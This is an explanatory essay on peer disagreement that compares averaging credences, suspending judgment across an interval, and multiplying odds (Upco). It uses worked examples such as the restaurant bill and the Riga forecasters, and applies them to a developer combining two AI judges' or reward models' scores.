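# When two competent evaluators keep disagreeing: averaging their scores or suspending judgment

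## What is the choice when two competent evaluators disagree?

Peer disagreement is disagreement between parties who are equally competent on a question and have the same evidence about it. Philosophers have mostly treated it as a problem for the parties themselves, who must decide whether to revise their views when they learn that an equally competent person disagrees. The same problem faces anyone who collects verdicts from several sources, such as an editor with two referees or a developer who has two AI systems grade the same text.

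Suppose two evaluators, A and B, read the same answer to a question and judge whether it is correct. A puts the probability that it is correct at 1/4, and B puts it at 3/4. They have the same material, and their past records on answers of this kind are equally good. Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, uses the same two probabilities in an example where two friends guess whether a third will drink more than three beers that night.

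An evaluator is any person or system that gives a verdict or score on a case. Evaluators include human graders, reward models and AI judges. Developers train a reward model to score an AI system's outputs, then use its scores to train the system or to select among its outputs. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs, often against a written rubric. A and B each report a credence, which is a degree of confidence in a claim from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

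A and B are epistemic peers, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally competent on the question. Brössel and Eder define the term in roughly this way in *Disagreement*. Elga (2007) uses a less demanding definition in *Reflection and Disagreement*, where you count a friend as a peer if you think beforehand that, should the two of you disagree, you are equally likely to be mistaken. Two graders who consult different reference books may be equally likely to err, which makes them peers only in Elga's sense. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, adds that peers must be equal in accuracy, since equally rational people who start from different assumptions can disagree without either being irrational.

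First-order evidence bears directly on the answer, such as the steps of its argument or a textbook that contradicts it. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. In an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), a doctor works out the dose for a patient and then learns that she herself has taken a drug that makes 99% of people blunder at this kind of task. The news is evidence about the quality of her working, not about what the patient needs, and she ought to have the dose checked even if she is in the unaffected 1%. When A learns of B's 3/4, A is in a milder version of the doctor's position. The answer looks the same as before, but A now has some reason to suspect a misreading. In an interview with the website 3:16, Christensen called higher-order evidence "a weird, indirect sort of evidence".

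### Three responses

A and B can average. Each gives the two credences equal weight and adopts the mean:

½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = ½

Brössel and Eder call this the Straight Averaging Rule, and much of the literature calls it splitting the difference. Its main attraction is that it treats A and B equally, since nothing in the case favours either of them.

They can also suspend judgment over the range from 1/4 to 3/4, agreeing that the credence the evidence supports lies somewhere in it without committing to any particular value. Weber calls this spreading the difference and thinks it is a more natural way to give a peer equal weight than averaging. He argues that the two learn from their disagreement that at least one of them has misread the evidence, which gives neither a reason to think the midpoint is correct.

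Or they can stay where they are, A at 1/4 and B at 3/4. This is the steadfast response. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes a whole spectrum of positions between it and equal weight, and a formula in Weber's paper makes the spectrum easy to see. Let x be the weight that A gives to B's credence. Then

A's new credence = x × ¾ + (1 − x) × ¼

With x = 0, A is steadfast, and with x = ½, A averages. If both evaluators choose x = ¼, A moves up to 3/8 and B moves down to 5/8, so they still disagree, but by half as much as before. Elga calls this kind of compromise the extra weight view, because each evaluator gives their own verdict more weight than the other's. No choice of x amounts to suspending across the interval, because every choice yields a single number, which an evaluator who suspends declines to give.

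In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler trace the choice between averaging and suspending judgment to two ways of interpreting a disagreement. On one, B's verdict is additional informed opinion, something like a second measurement, and A should use it to improve on A's own verdict. On the other, the disagreement is a sign that something has gone wrong, and A should become less certain. Both interpretations fit A and B, which is a large part of why the choice is hard.

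It also matters who is choosing. Brössel and Eder point out that the averaging rule can serve one of the peers, a group that must act together, or a bystander, such as a patient with two physicians, and they leave open whether all of them should respond alike. The steadfast response is mostly unavailable to a bystander. The patient has no earlier verdict to keep, and could only side with one physician without a reason to think that one is better. A developer with two AI judges is usually in the patient's position, so the choice is mainly between averaging and suspending judgment.

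### What "suspending judgment" can mean

In ordinary speech, someone who suspends judgment on whether an answer is correct believes neither that it is correct nor that it is incorrect. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that suspending judgment also requires an attitude of indecision. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it. Nor has a man who starts to consider a question and forgets it when the plumber interrupts him. Similarly, in grading, an answer that no evaluator has examined differs from one that two evaluators have examined and left open.

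Even with Friedman's repair, the vocabulary of believing, disbelieving and suspending is too coarse to describe the disagreement between A and B. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) defends, against an argument of Friedman's, the view that belief is credence 1, disbelief is credence 0, and suspension is any precise credence in between. On that view, A and B would both have been suspending judgment before they compared judgments, so in those terms they would have nothing to disagree about. Kelly raises a related difficulty, which is that an atheist and an agnostic have no attitude halfway between disbelief and suspension to share. Credences avoid this problem, because an atheist at 0.1 and an agnostic at 0.5 can meet at 0.3.

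Many writers equate suspending judgment with having a credence of exactly 1/2. For A and B, that is also the average, but an example from Elkin and Wheeler shows that averaging and suspending judgment can give different results. If you are 0.8 confident of rain in Riga tomorrow and your equally expert colleague is 0.9 confident, the average is 0.85. Suspending judgment would mean retreating to 1/2, which would be foolish for either of you because you both think rain is far more likely than heads on a fair coin.

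In the remaining sense, Weber's, suspending judgment means committing to no value within a range. In Riga this leaves everything from 0.8 to 0.9 open and rules out 1/2, so it keeps the point on which the two forecasters agree. For A and B it leaves everything from 1/4 to 3/4 open. Weber distinguishes this from having a middling credence. An evaluator with credence 1/2 takes the definite position that the answer is exactly as likely to be correct as not, while one who suspends across the interval is undecided even about that. The usual formal representation is a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent one state of opinion. Only this sense gives a real rival to averaging, and "suspending judgment across an interval" refers to it alone.

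The literature uses these terms less consistently. *Being neutral*, for instance, treats agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgment as three different ways of being neutral on a question, and counts only agnosticism as the same kind of attitude as belief.

### The same average from different situations

Suppose now that A and B had reported other numbers.

| Credences of A and B | Average | Values that suspending leaves open |
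|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 only |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |

If both evaluators have a credence of 1/2, they agree that the evidence favours neither side, and averaging and suspending judgment give the same result. If their credences are 1/4 and 3/4, they lean opposite ways, though neither would be very surprised to be wrong. If their credences are 0 and 1, both are certain, and one of them is as wrong as a credence can be.

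Someone who sees only an average score of 1/2 can't tell whether both evaluators gave 1/2 or one gave 0 and the other gave 1, and so doesn't know what to do next. If both gave 1/2, they lack evidence about the answer, and it makes sense to look for some. If they gave 0 and 1, the evidence may well be conclusive already, and the sensible step is to find out which of them made a mistake.

The last row also needs a small correction, which Weber makes in a footnote. When there is an easy way to check who is right, as when two people have done the same sum, the first-order evidence clearly supports one result, but the peers do not know which. Weber argues that only the values 0 and 1 then stay open, since neither peer has any reason to suppose that the sum supports a credence of 0.4.

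### The restaurant bill

The best-known example in this literature, from Christensen, is about splitting a dinner bill. Five friends can all see the total, and they agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. Two of them do the arithmetic in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and the other becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two have divided many bills this way. They usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Tonight neither is tired, neither has had more wine than the other, and both feel as sure as they usually do.

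One could average the two answers and get $44, but neither friend calculated that amount, and it can be correct only if both made a mistake. Christensen instead proposes that the first friend should become less confident of $43 and more confident of $45, until the two amounts have roughly equal credence. This also takes an average, but of the friends' confidence in each answer.

To illustrate the difference, suppose each friend gives 0.90 to their own amount, 0.04 to the other's, and 0.06 to all remaining amounts together.

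- $43: (0.90 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.47
- $45: (0.04 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.47
- every other amount together: (0.06 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.06

So the averaged credences make $44, the average of the answers, very unlikely. The advice to "take the average" is incomplete until someone specifies what to average.

Averaging the answers themselves sometimes makes sense. Kelly imagines two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees, though he uses them only to argue that neither reading deserves more trust. If such instruments tend to be off by a few degrees in either direction, 70 is a reasonable estimate, even though neither thermometer shows it. Errors in mental arithmetic tend to be different. If someone forgets to carry a digit, there is no particular reason for the correct total to lie halfway between their answer and someone else's.

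Christensen also varies the story so that the second friend announces $450 each, which is more than the whole bill. The first friend then hardly needs to change their answer, because checking that a share doesn't exceed the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and there is no sign that the second friend did this. Two people can therefore be peers at dividing bills in general and still deserve unequal weight on a particular bill. The case of A and B avoids this complication because 1/4 and 3/4 are both reasonable scores, and neither suggests that an evaluator skipped a check.

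### Why a quality score needs more care

A's 1/4 and B's 3/4 are both credences, which Elkin and Wheeler explain in the traditional way, through prices. To have credence 0.4 in rain is to regard 40 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a contract that pays one euro if it rains. For a contract that pays one euro if the answer is correct, A's fair price is 25 cents and B's is 75, so the size of their disagreement has a definite meaning.

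A mark of 7 out of 10 for an essay's quality has no such anchor. Suppose A gives an essay 6 and B gives it 8. B may think better of the essay than A does. Or they may agree about it completely, but A keeps 8 for the best work of the year while B gives 8 to anything competent. In that case, the average of 7 would be a compromise between two marking habits. Two evaluators can also disagree but give the same mark, as when both give 7 and one means "good" while the other means "barely adequate".

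Brössel and Eder report a similar case from science. Pathologists studied identical liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, and whether they classified the borderline slides as cancerous depended on their value judgments. The same difficulty arises with machines, because nothing guarantees that two separately trained reward models use a common scale.

Suspending judgment does not help here either. If the two evaluators hold the same opinion but use the scale differently, the range from 6 to 8 is as doubtful as the average of 7. Whoever collects the marks first has to find out how each evaluator uses the scale, for example by having both score the same batch of essays, or ask for something with a fixed meaning, such as the probability that a given answer is correct.

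## What is the case for averaging their scores?

There are two main arguments for averaging. The symmetry argument is that A and B are peers, so neither verdict should count for more than the other. The accuracy argument is a mathematical comparison of how far the average and the individual scores lie from the truth. Philosophers have mostly discussed the symmetry argument, but the accuracy argument supports averaging more directly.

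### Why neither verdict should count for more

Elga calls the view that peers' verdicts deserve the same weight the Equal Weight View, and he argues for it with a horse race. You and a friend watch the same race. You become confident that one horse won, and your friend becomes equally confident that another did. The argument then runs:

1. Before the race, you thought that if the two of you disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right.
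2. The disagreement gives you no evidence that you are the better judge.
3. So you should still think that each of you is equally likely to be right.
4. So you should give neither verdict more weight than the other.

Step 1 is what Elga means by counting your friend as a peer, so most of the dispute is about step 2. He defends step 2 by supposing that you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy, and you would conclude that you were the better judge even though nobody had told you who won any of the races. Elga compares this to testing your colour vision by looking at walls and noting that each wall is the colour it looks to you. The same reasoning rules out giving your own verdict less weight than your friend's.

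Christensen defends step 2 by considering what the evaluators would have said before they disagreed. Two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data, and one arrives at a 55% chance of rain and the other at 45%. Beforehand, each would have said that if they reached these two numbers, they were equally likely to have made a mistake. The first now has an argument for 55% that she finds convincing, but she knew in advance that she would have a convincing argument for whatever number she reached, so having one can't count in her favour. Christensen also imagines two friends with watches of the same make and age, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20, and neither friend would trust a watch more because they were wearing it.

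In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen generalizes this into a principle called Independence. When you decide how far to trust someone else's belief, you should set aside the reasoning that led you to your own. Otherwise you could dismiss any peer by pointing out that they had reached the wrong answer.

One case is awkward for this principle. You divide a restaurant bill on paper, check it several times with a calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend, who also seemed to be checking carefully, says she consistently got $45. Many people think you should hardly change your mind, but your only reason for distrusting her seems to be that $43 is correct. Christensen suggests another reason. Two people who really check a sum this carefully almost never get different answers, so one of you is probably joking or impaired, and you can rule that out more easily for yourself than for her.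 This defence seems reasonable, but someone who is only listening to the two of you can't use it to favour either answer.

Kelly raises another objection, which Elga calls the right-reasons view: if A has read the evidence correctly and B hasn't, A has no reason to move toward B's score. Christensen replies with the example of a diner who gets $43 while seventeen expert calculators at the same table all get $45. The diner would be irrational to remain as confident as before, even if $43 happened to be right. This reply seems decisive against the extreme version of Kelly's view. It is less effective against a modest version, also described by Elga, in which the person who reasoned well should move, but less than halfway.

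Neither version is much use to a developer with two AI judges. To follow either, the developer would first have to find out which judge read the evidence correctly, and would then no longer need a rule for handling the disagreement. The symmetry argument is therefore strongest for a bystander, although philosophers developed it mainly for the people who disagree.

The two opinions can deserve unequal weight when you know something relevant about the particular occasion. In one of Elga's examples, you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and the two of you disagree on a very hot day. If you thought beforehand that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements, you should now be 80% confident that your friend is mistaken. The weights depend on how reliable you would have expected each of you to be under these conditions, before you thought about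 the disputed question.

### Does equal weight mean the average?

According to Weber, the standard interpretation of equal weight is that peers should adopt the arithmetic mean of their credences. The symmetry argument doesn't establish that they should. Elga writes that his view does not in general call for simple averaging, and Jehle and Fitelson's *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) treats averaging as only one way to make a rather vague idea precise.

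Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, think the essential requirement is anonymity, which means that a rule's result depends only on which credences the peers report and not on who reports which. Averaging meets this requirement, but so do many other rules. For example, A and B could both adopt the higher of their two credences, which would be strange but wouldn't favour either evaluator.

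What is wrong with always taking the higher credence is that it favours the claim over its negation. If we forbid that as well, we get a stronger result for A and B. Let f(x, y) be the credence that a rule recommends when A reports x and B reports y. Swapping the evaluators should make no difference:

f(¼, ¾) = f(¾, ¼)

Now ask both evaluators for the probability that the answer is *incorrect*. A gives ¾ and B gives ¼, and the rule should recommend 1 minus whatever it recommended before:

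f(¾, ¼) = 1 − f(¼, ¾)

Together these give f(¼, ¾) = 1 − f(¼, ¾), so f(¼, ¾) = ½. Any rule that is even-handed in both ways and returns a single number must therefore return the average for these two scores.

This is a good argument for 1/2 in the case of A and B, but it depends on their credences being mirror images. For two forecasters at 0.8 and 0.9, 0.85 is only one of the answers that the same requirements allow. The argument also assumes that the rule must return a single number. Leaving open everything from 1/4 to 3/4 is just as even-handed, so symmetry gives no reason to prefer averaging to suspending judgment across the interval.

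Christensen gives a separate argument for meeting in the middle. A doctor has credence 0.65 in one diagnosis and 0.35 in another, and her colleague has the reverse. If the colleague's reasoning is known to be slightly more reliable, the doctor should base the treatment on the colleague's preferred diagnosis. She should therefore move a little more than halfway toward the colleague's credences, so with an exact peer she should move halfway, or close to it. The argument is persuasive, but 0.65 and 0.35 are also symmetric around 1/2. Every even-handed rule that returns a single number gives 1/2 for them, so the example can't show that averaging is better than its rivals.

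### The accuracy argument

Suppose now that two evaluators give an essay the scores x₁ and x₂, that they use the scale in the same way, and that the essay has a true score t. Let m be the mean of the two scores, and let d be half the distance between them. If x₁ is the higher score, then x₁ = m + d and x₂ = m − d. Their squared errors are

(x₁ − t)² = (m − t)² + 2d(m − t) + d²

(x₂ − t)² = (m − t)² − 2d(m − t) + d²

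When we average these, the middle terms cancel and leave (m − t)² + d². Since d² = (x₁ − x₂)²/4,

(m − t)² = average of the two squared errors − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

The last term is positive whenever the evaluators disagree, so the squared error of the mean is smaller than the average squared error of the two scores. The more they disagree, the larger the gain. This holds whatever the true score is, and it doesn't require the evaluators to be independent, unbiased or even competent.

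Suppose two evaluators give scores of 6 and 9, whose mean is 7.5. If the true score is 8, the squared errors of their scores are 4 and 1, which average 2.5, while the squared error of the mean is 0.25. If the true score is 10, the squared errors are 16 and 1, which average 8.5, while the squared error of the mean is 6.25. In both cases, the squared error of the mean is 2.25 lower than the average squared error of the two scores.

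If a developer picks one of the two scores by tossing a coin, the expected squared error is the average of the two scores' squared errors. The mean of two different scores always has a smaller squared error than that, so averaging beats a random pick. But it doesn't always beat the better evaluator. When the true score is 10, the evaluator who said 9 is off by 1 and the mean is off by 2.5, so a developer who knew which evaluator to trust would have done better to use the 9.

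If the true score is 8, one evaluator is too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. Psychologists who study advice call this bracketing, because the two scores lie on either side of the truth. If the true score is 10, both evaluators are too low and their errors don't cancel. Measured by plain distance instead of squared error, the mean then does no better than picking one of the two scores at random. The scores are 4 and 1 away from the truth, an average of 2.5, which is also the mean's distance. The mean still has a smaller squared error because squaring penalises one large miss more heavily than two moderate ones.

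The mean is closer to the true score than either evaluator's score only when the true score lies in the middle half of the interval between them. For scores of 6 and 9, that is between 6.75 and 8.25.

### Accuracy over many cases

Credences seem poorly suited to averaging by this standard. The answer that A and B are judging is either correct or incorrect, so the truth is 1 or 0, and their credences can't fall on opposite sides of it. On any single answer, the average is therefore no more accurate than the better of the two credences.

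Over many answers, though, A may be closer on some and B on others. The Brier score, which Christensen mentions as a way to compare the meteorologists' records, is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Because the identity above holds for each case, it also holds for the averages over a series:

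Brier score of the mean = average of the two Brier scores − (average squared disagreement)/4

The best argument for averaging the verdicts of peers is that if two evaluators have equal Brier scores over a series of cases and sometimes disagree, the mean of their verdicts has a better Brier score than either of them. On a single case, the mean may be less accurate than one of the evaluators. If one evaluator has a slightly better record, the mean still has a better score than both as long as the gap between their Brier scores is less than half their average squared disagreement.

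Averaging would improve the meteorologists' Brier scores by only 0.0025 if they always differed by 0.1, and A's and B's by 0.0625 if they always differed by 0.5. But suppose A says 1/4 and B says 3/4 on every answer in a long series, and half the answers turn out to be correct. Each evaluator then has a Brier score of 0.3125, and their average has a score of 0.25. Someone who said 1/2 every time without reading the answers would also score 0.25. Averaging improves on A and B here only by removing their unwarranted confidence, and it doesn't help the developer tell which answers are correct.

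The accuracy argument also does not provide a direct comparison between averaging and suspending judgment across an interval, because an evaluator who declines to give a number has no squared error to put into the formula. It gives someone who must report a single number a reason to average the two scores rather than pick one.

### Should the answer lie between the two verdicts?

The average of two differing verdicts always lies between them. Elkin and Wheeler turn this into a general requirement, the Reasonable Range Principle, which says that any new credence in a claim should lie between the peers' lowest and highest credences, inclusive. This rules out a retreat to 1/2 in their Riga example, where the forecasts were 0.8 and 0.9.

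The principle permits responses other than averaging, since a forecaster who refuses to change their mind also stays within the range. Elkin and Wheeler give the example of ten peers, nine of whom agree, and think the tenth may simply have to join the majority. If nine had a credence of 0.9 and one had 0.1, averaging would bring all ten to 0.82, so nine people would change their credence because of one who may well have made a mistake.

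Brössel and Eder call the same requirement Convexity in *How to Resolve Doxastic Disagreement*, and they argue for it from the purpose of a compromise. If the two forecasters settled on 0.95, the one at 0.8 would be better served if the group simply adopted the other's credence of 0.9, which is closer to 0.8. A procedure meant to reconcile two people shouldn't serve one of them worse than ignoring that person would. Brössel and Eder also point out that Convexity implies Unanimity, the requirement that peers who already share the same credence should keep it.

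Easwaran and colleagues think that two people who already agree should sometimes change their credences. In their version of the horse race, you and a peer each have a credence of 0.8 that the same horse won, and then you compare notes. They argue that you should both become more confident, since each of you has learned that a second fairly reliable observer saw the same thing. They call this effect synergy. Averaging can't produce it, because the average of 0.8 and 0.8 is still 0.8.

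### Multiplying odds instead

Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 and a credence of 0.9 to odds of 9. Upco multiplies the odds. For credences p and q, both peers adopt

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

In Riga, the new odds are 4 × 9 = 36, which is a probability of 36/37, or about 0.97. A and B have odds of 1/3 and 3, which multiply to 1, so Upco gives them a probability of 1/2. Any rule that is even-handed in both ways and returns a single number must give the same result.

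| Credences | Average | Upco |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

The Upco rule comes from Bayes' theorem. To update on a colleague's credence, you multiply your own odds by the probability that your colleague would report that credence if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would report it if the claim is false. Most people don't have these probabilities ready, so Easwaran and colleagues assume that the probability of a report of q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. A report of 0.9 is then nine times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies your odds by 9. Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco as a shortcut and don't claim that it gives reasonable results in every case. It also avoids some problems with order and with judgments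 of independence that affect averaging.

The last row of the table comes from Christensen's example. A doctor works out the dose of a drug and is 0.97 confident that it is right. She asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at the same dose with 0.96 confidence. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 0.965. Christensen thinks it would be rational for her to become more confident instead, and Easwaran and colleagues agree.

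The doctor thought there was a 3% chance that the dose was wrong, and her colleague thinks there is a 4% chance. Elkin and Wheeler call it absurd for the doctor to lower her estimate below 3% after hearing her colleague's. They argue that she could do so only if she believed her colleague's judgment was biased away from the truth in a way that her own is not, which would mean she did not regard her colleague as a peer.

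This objection leaves out that the colleague reached the 4% before she knew that anyone else had arrived at the same dose, and that it mostly reflects the chance that she made a slip. If the two doctors' slips are independent, the chance that both calculations are right is 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.9312, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012. Since the doctors arrived at the same dose, they are either both right or both wrong, so the chance that they are right is 0.9312 / (0.9312 + 0.0012), or about 0.999, as in the table. If there are many possible wrong doses, the chance that both doctors made mistakes and arrived at the same one is even smaller than 0.0012.

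Suppose instead that both doctors are sure of the arithmetic but doubt a laboratory report they both used, because it might contain an error. If it does, they are both wrong for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the report is accurate, and Elkin and Wheeler are right that the doctor has no reason to become more confident.

The answer depends on whether the evaluators' errors are independent once we fix whether the claim is true. Easwaran and colleagues state their basic rule for peers with completely independent evidence, while Elkin and Wheeler consider peers with the same evidence. That difference explains much of their disagreement, but it isn't quite the right distinction. In the dosage case, two doctors can share all their evidence about a patient and still make independent errors.

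It can be hard to tell whether two evaluators are responding to the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who sort male chicks from female ones by sight and can't say how they do it. Looking at the same chick, one is 0.7 confident that it is male and the other is 0.9 confident. If they respond to the same features, a credence somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9 is sensible. If they respond to different features, they have two separate pieces of evidence, and Upco gives 0.95. The developer with two AI judges has the same problem, since both judges read the same answer but may or may not respond to the same features of it.

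Treating someone's credence as evidence also makes sense when the question isn't about a single event. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) reports that, for opinions about objective chance, the Upco rule, which multiplies the two opinions, in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. If you start with no view about a coin's bias and see 7 heads in 10 tosses, and a friend sees 8 heads in 10 other tosses, multiplying your opinions gives the opinion of someone who saw 15 heads in 20. If you had both watched the same 10 tosses, the rule would have counted each toss twice.

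Even with independent evidence, Upco needs a starting point. We got 0.97 for Riga by assuming that rain was as likely as not before either forecaster looked at the data. Suppose instead they both knew that it rains there on 95% of days at this time of year, or odds of 19. Each forecaster's odds already include that fact, so multiplying them counts it twice, and we have to divide by 19 to correct for this. This gives 4 × 9 / 19, or about 1.9, which is a probability of about 0.65. Both forecasters had found evidence against rain, which brought them down from 0.95 to 0.8 and 0.9. Their combined evidence is stronger than either had separately, so the right answer is below both forecasts, even though both forecasters think that rain is likely.

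## What does an average lose?

When two evaluators disagree about two claims, averaging can lose their agreement about how the claims are related. Elkin and Wheeler show this with two meteorologists who have the same data. The first has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain in Riga tomorrow, and the second has 0.55. They also disagree about whether a biased coin tossed today will land heads, with credences of 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather.

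Two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Learning about one event then leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Each meteorologist treats heads and rain as independent. The first's credence that both happen is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the second's is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33.

| Outcome | First | Second | Average | Product of the averaged credences |
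|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, rain | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.205 | 0.190 |
| Heads, no rain | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.195 | 0.210 |
| Tails, rain | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.270 | 0.285 |
| Tails, no rain | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.330 | 0.315 |

The average credence in heads and rain together is 0.205, but the averaged credences are 0.4 for heads and 0.475 for rain, and their product is 0.19. Meteorologists who adopt the average must therefore change their forecast once the coin lands. Their credence in rain becomes 0.205 / 0.4, or about 0.51, after heads and 0.27 / 0.6 = 0.45 after tails.

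Let h₁ and h₂ be the two credences in heads, and r₁ and r₂ the two credences in rain. The discrepancy is then

average of the products − product of the averages = (h₁ − h₂)(r₁ − r₂)/4

For these numbers, the discrepancy is 0.015. It is zero only if the meteorologists agree about at least one of the two events, and it grows as their credences move apart. *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology* (Elkin 2017) uses credences of 0.2 and 0.8 for heads, and 0.4 and 0.6 for rain, which doubles the discrepancy to 0.03.

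The averaged credences are those of someone who is sure that one of the two meteorologists has exactly the right probabilities for everything, and thinks it equally likely to be either. For that person, heads is evidence about which meteorologist to believe. The second gave heads three times the probability the first did, so after heads the second is three times as likely to be the one who is right. The forecast for rain becomes ¼ × 0.4 + ¾ × 0.55, which is the same 0.51.

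Averaging can even reverse a connection that both evaluators accept. Jehle and Fitelson give an abstract example, which we can restate as two judges' credences about an answer neither has seen yet.

| The next answer is | First judge | Second judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| long and correct | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| long and incorrect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| short and correct | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
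| short and incorrect | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

The first judge's credence that the answer is correct is 0.40, and it falls to 0.33 if the answer is long. The second judge's falls from 0.70 to 0.69. Both think that length counts slightly against an answer. But when their credences are averaged, learning that the answer is long raises the probability that it is correct from 0.55 to 0.59.

### The betting argument

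Elkin and Wheeler think a good response to disagreement should satisfy a principle they call Preservation of Irrelevant Evidence. Suppose every peer thinks their credence in A should stay the same whether or not B is true, and still thinks so after learning of the disagreement. B should then also be irrelevant to A in the credences they settle on.

To show that violating the principle is irrational, Elkin and Wheeler imagine that the meteorologists adopt the average but still believe that the coin is irrelevant to the rain. The meteorologists then have two fair prices for a ticket that pays €100 if the coin lands heads and it rains. The ticket is worth €20.50 according to the averaged joint credence, but €19 if they multiply the separate credences. A gambler offers them four deals, each of which looks fair by one of the two methods.

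| The meteorologists | Ticket pays | Price | Worth by the average | Worth by the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sell | €100 on heads and rain | €20.50 | €20.50 | €19.00 |
| sell | €225 on tails and rain | €60.75 | €60.75 | €64.13 |
| buy | €70 on heads and rain | €13.30 | €14.35 | €13.30 |
| buy | €120 on tails and rain | €34.20 | €32.40 | €34.20 |

By the average, the two sales are fair and the two purchases lose €0.75 in expectation. By the product, the purchases are fair and the sales lose about €1.88. (Elkin and Wheeler print a price of €32.20 for the last ticket, which seems to be a slip, because at that price the meteorologists would expect to gain.)

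Elkin and Wheeler call this a sure loss in expectation, which is weaker than a guaranteed loss because the meteorologists lose money only with tails and rain. They collect €81.25 and pay out €47.50, so they are €33.75 ahead if it doesn't rain, and they are still €3.75 ahead with heads and rain. The point is clearer in a simpler trade, where the gambler sells them the €100 ticket for €20.50 and buys it back for €19. If they regard both prices as fair, they lose €1.50 whatever happens.

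The argument proves that nobody can consistently hold both the averaged credences and the belief that the coin is irrelevant, but it doesn't prove which of the two should go. One could keep the average and accept that the coin is now relevant, but Elkin and Wheeler reply that the meteorologists should then be willing to pay to learn how it landed. Suppose someone offers them a ticket for €48 that pays €100 if it rains. At a credence of 0.475, they would decline. If they could see the coin first, they would buy the ticket after heads, when it is worth €51.25 to them, so seeing the coin is worth 0.4 × €3.25 = €1.30. Elkin and Wheeler find it absurd to pay for a coin toss to forecast the weather.

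### Does the lost independence matter?

In *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, Lehrer and Wagner (1983) had already answered an earlier version of the objection, by the philosopher Robert Laddaga, partly with a theorem. Suppose a rule for combining opinions gives an outcome probability zero whenever everyone does, and the group's probability for each outcome depends only on the probabilities the individuals give that outcome. With three or more outcomes, the rule must be a weighted average. If it must also treat events as independent whenever all the individuals do, then one individual has all the weight.

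Lehrer and Wagner would rather give up independence, because they think much of it is accidental. Suppose you give racehorses a, b, c and d chances of 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9 of winning a race. The chance that a or b wins is 2/3, and the chance that b or c wins is 1/3. Both statements are true only if b wins, which has a chance of 2/9, the product of 2/3 and 1/3. The two statements are therefore independent, but you probably didn't intend this and have no reason to care about it. If averaging your numbers with someone else's removes the independence, Lehrer and Wagner consider the loss "nothing to get excited about".

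This is convincing for the horses. The meteorologists, however, believe that the coin and the rain are independent because of what they know about coins and weather, and they would still believe it if their numbers changed. Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that independence can matter, for example in repeated trials, and that averaging may then produce puzzling results. Their reply shows that a rule needn't preserve every judgment of independence that the evaluators share, but it gives no reason to discard one they have good grounds for.

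### When a disagreement should create a connection

Sometimes evaluators who agree that two events are independent should themselves give up that belief. In another of Elkin and Wheeler's examples, two urns have the same contents, 99 balls of one colour and one of the other. One peer is sure that 99 balls in each urn are red, and the other is sure that 99 in each are white. Before they talk, neither suspects that they disagree, and each thinks that a draw from the first urn gives no evidence about the next draw from the second, since each is already sure what is in both.

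Once the peers discover the disagreement, a red ball from the first urn is strong evidence that the first peer is right, and therefore that the second urn is mostly red too. The average correctly raises the probability of red from the second urn from 0.5 to 0.98 after a red ball from the first. Elkin and Wheeler's principle doesn't forbid the change, because it applies only when no peer changes their mind about irrelevance after learning of the disagreement.

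The urn case differs from the meteorologists' case because a single unknown fact, the majority colour, determines the probabilities for both urns. Nothing similar connects the coin with the rain, unless whatever misled one meteorologist about the coin also misled them about the weather.

The same question comes up when two evaluators grade two unrelated answers and a developer wants to know whether both answers are correct. In an example Weber discusses, one person gives probability 3/4 to each of two independent claims and the other gives 1/4 to each. Multiplying each person's probabilities gives 9/16 and 1/16, which average to 5/16. Averaging first gives 1/2 for each claim, and the product is 1/4. Weber prefers 1/4, because it is incoherent to give 1/2 to each of two independent claims but 5/16 to both together. That seems right if the evaluator who is closer on one answer is no more likely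 to be closer on the other. But if one of them is too lenient, or too harsh, on every answer, then 5/16 is the better figure, and the answers are no longer independent for the developer. To choose between the two figures, the developer would have to know whether an evaluator who errs on one answer tends to err the same way on others.

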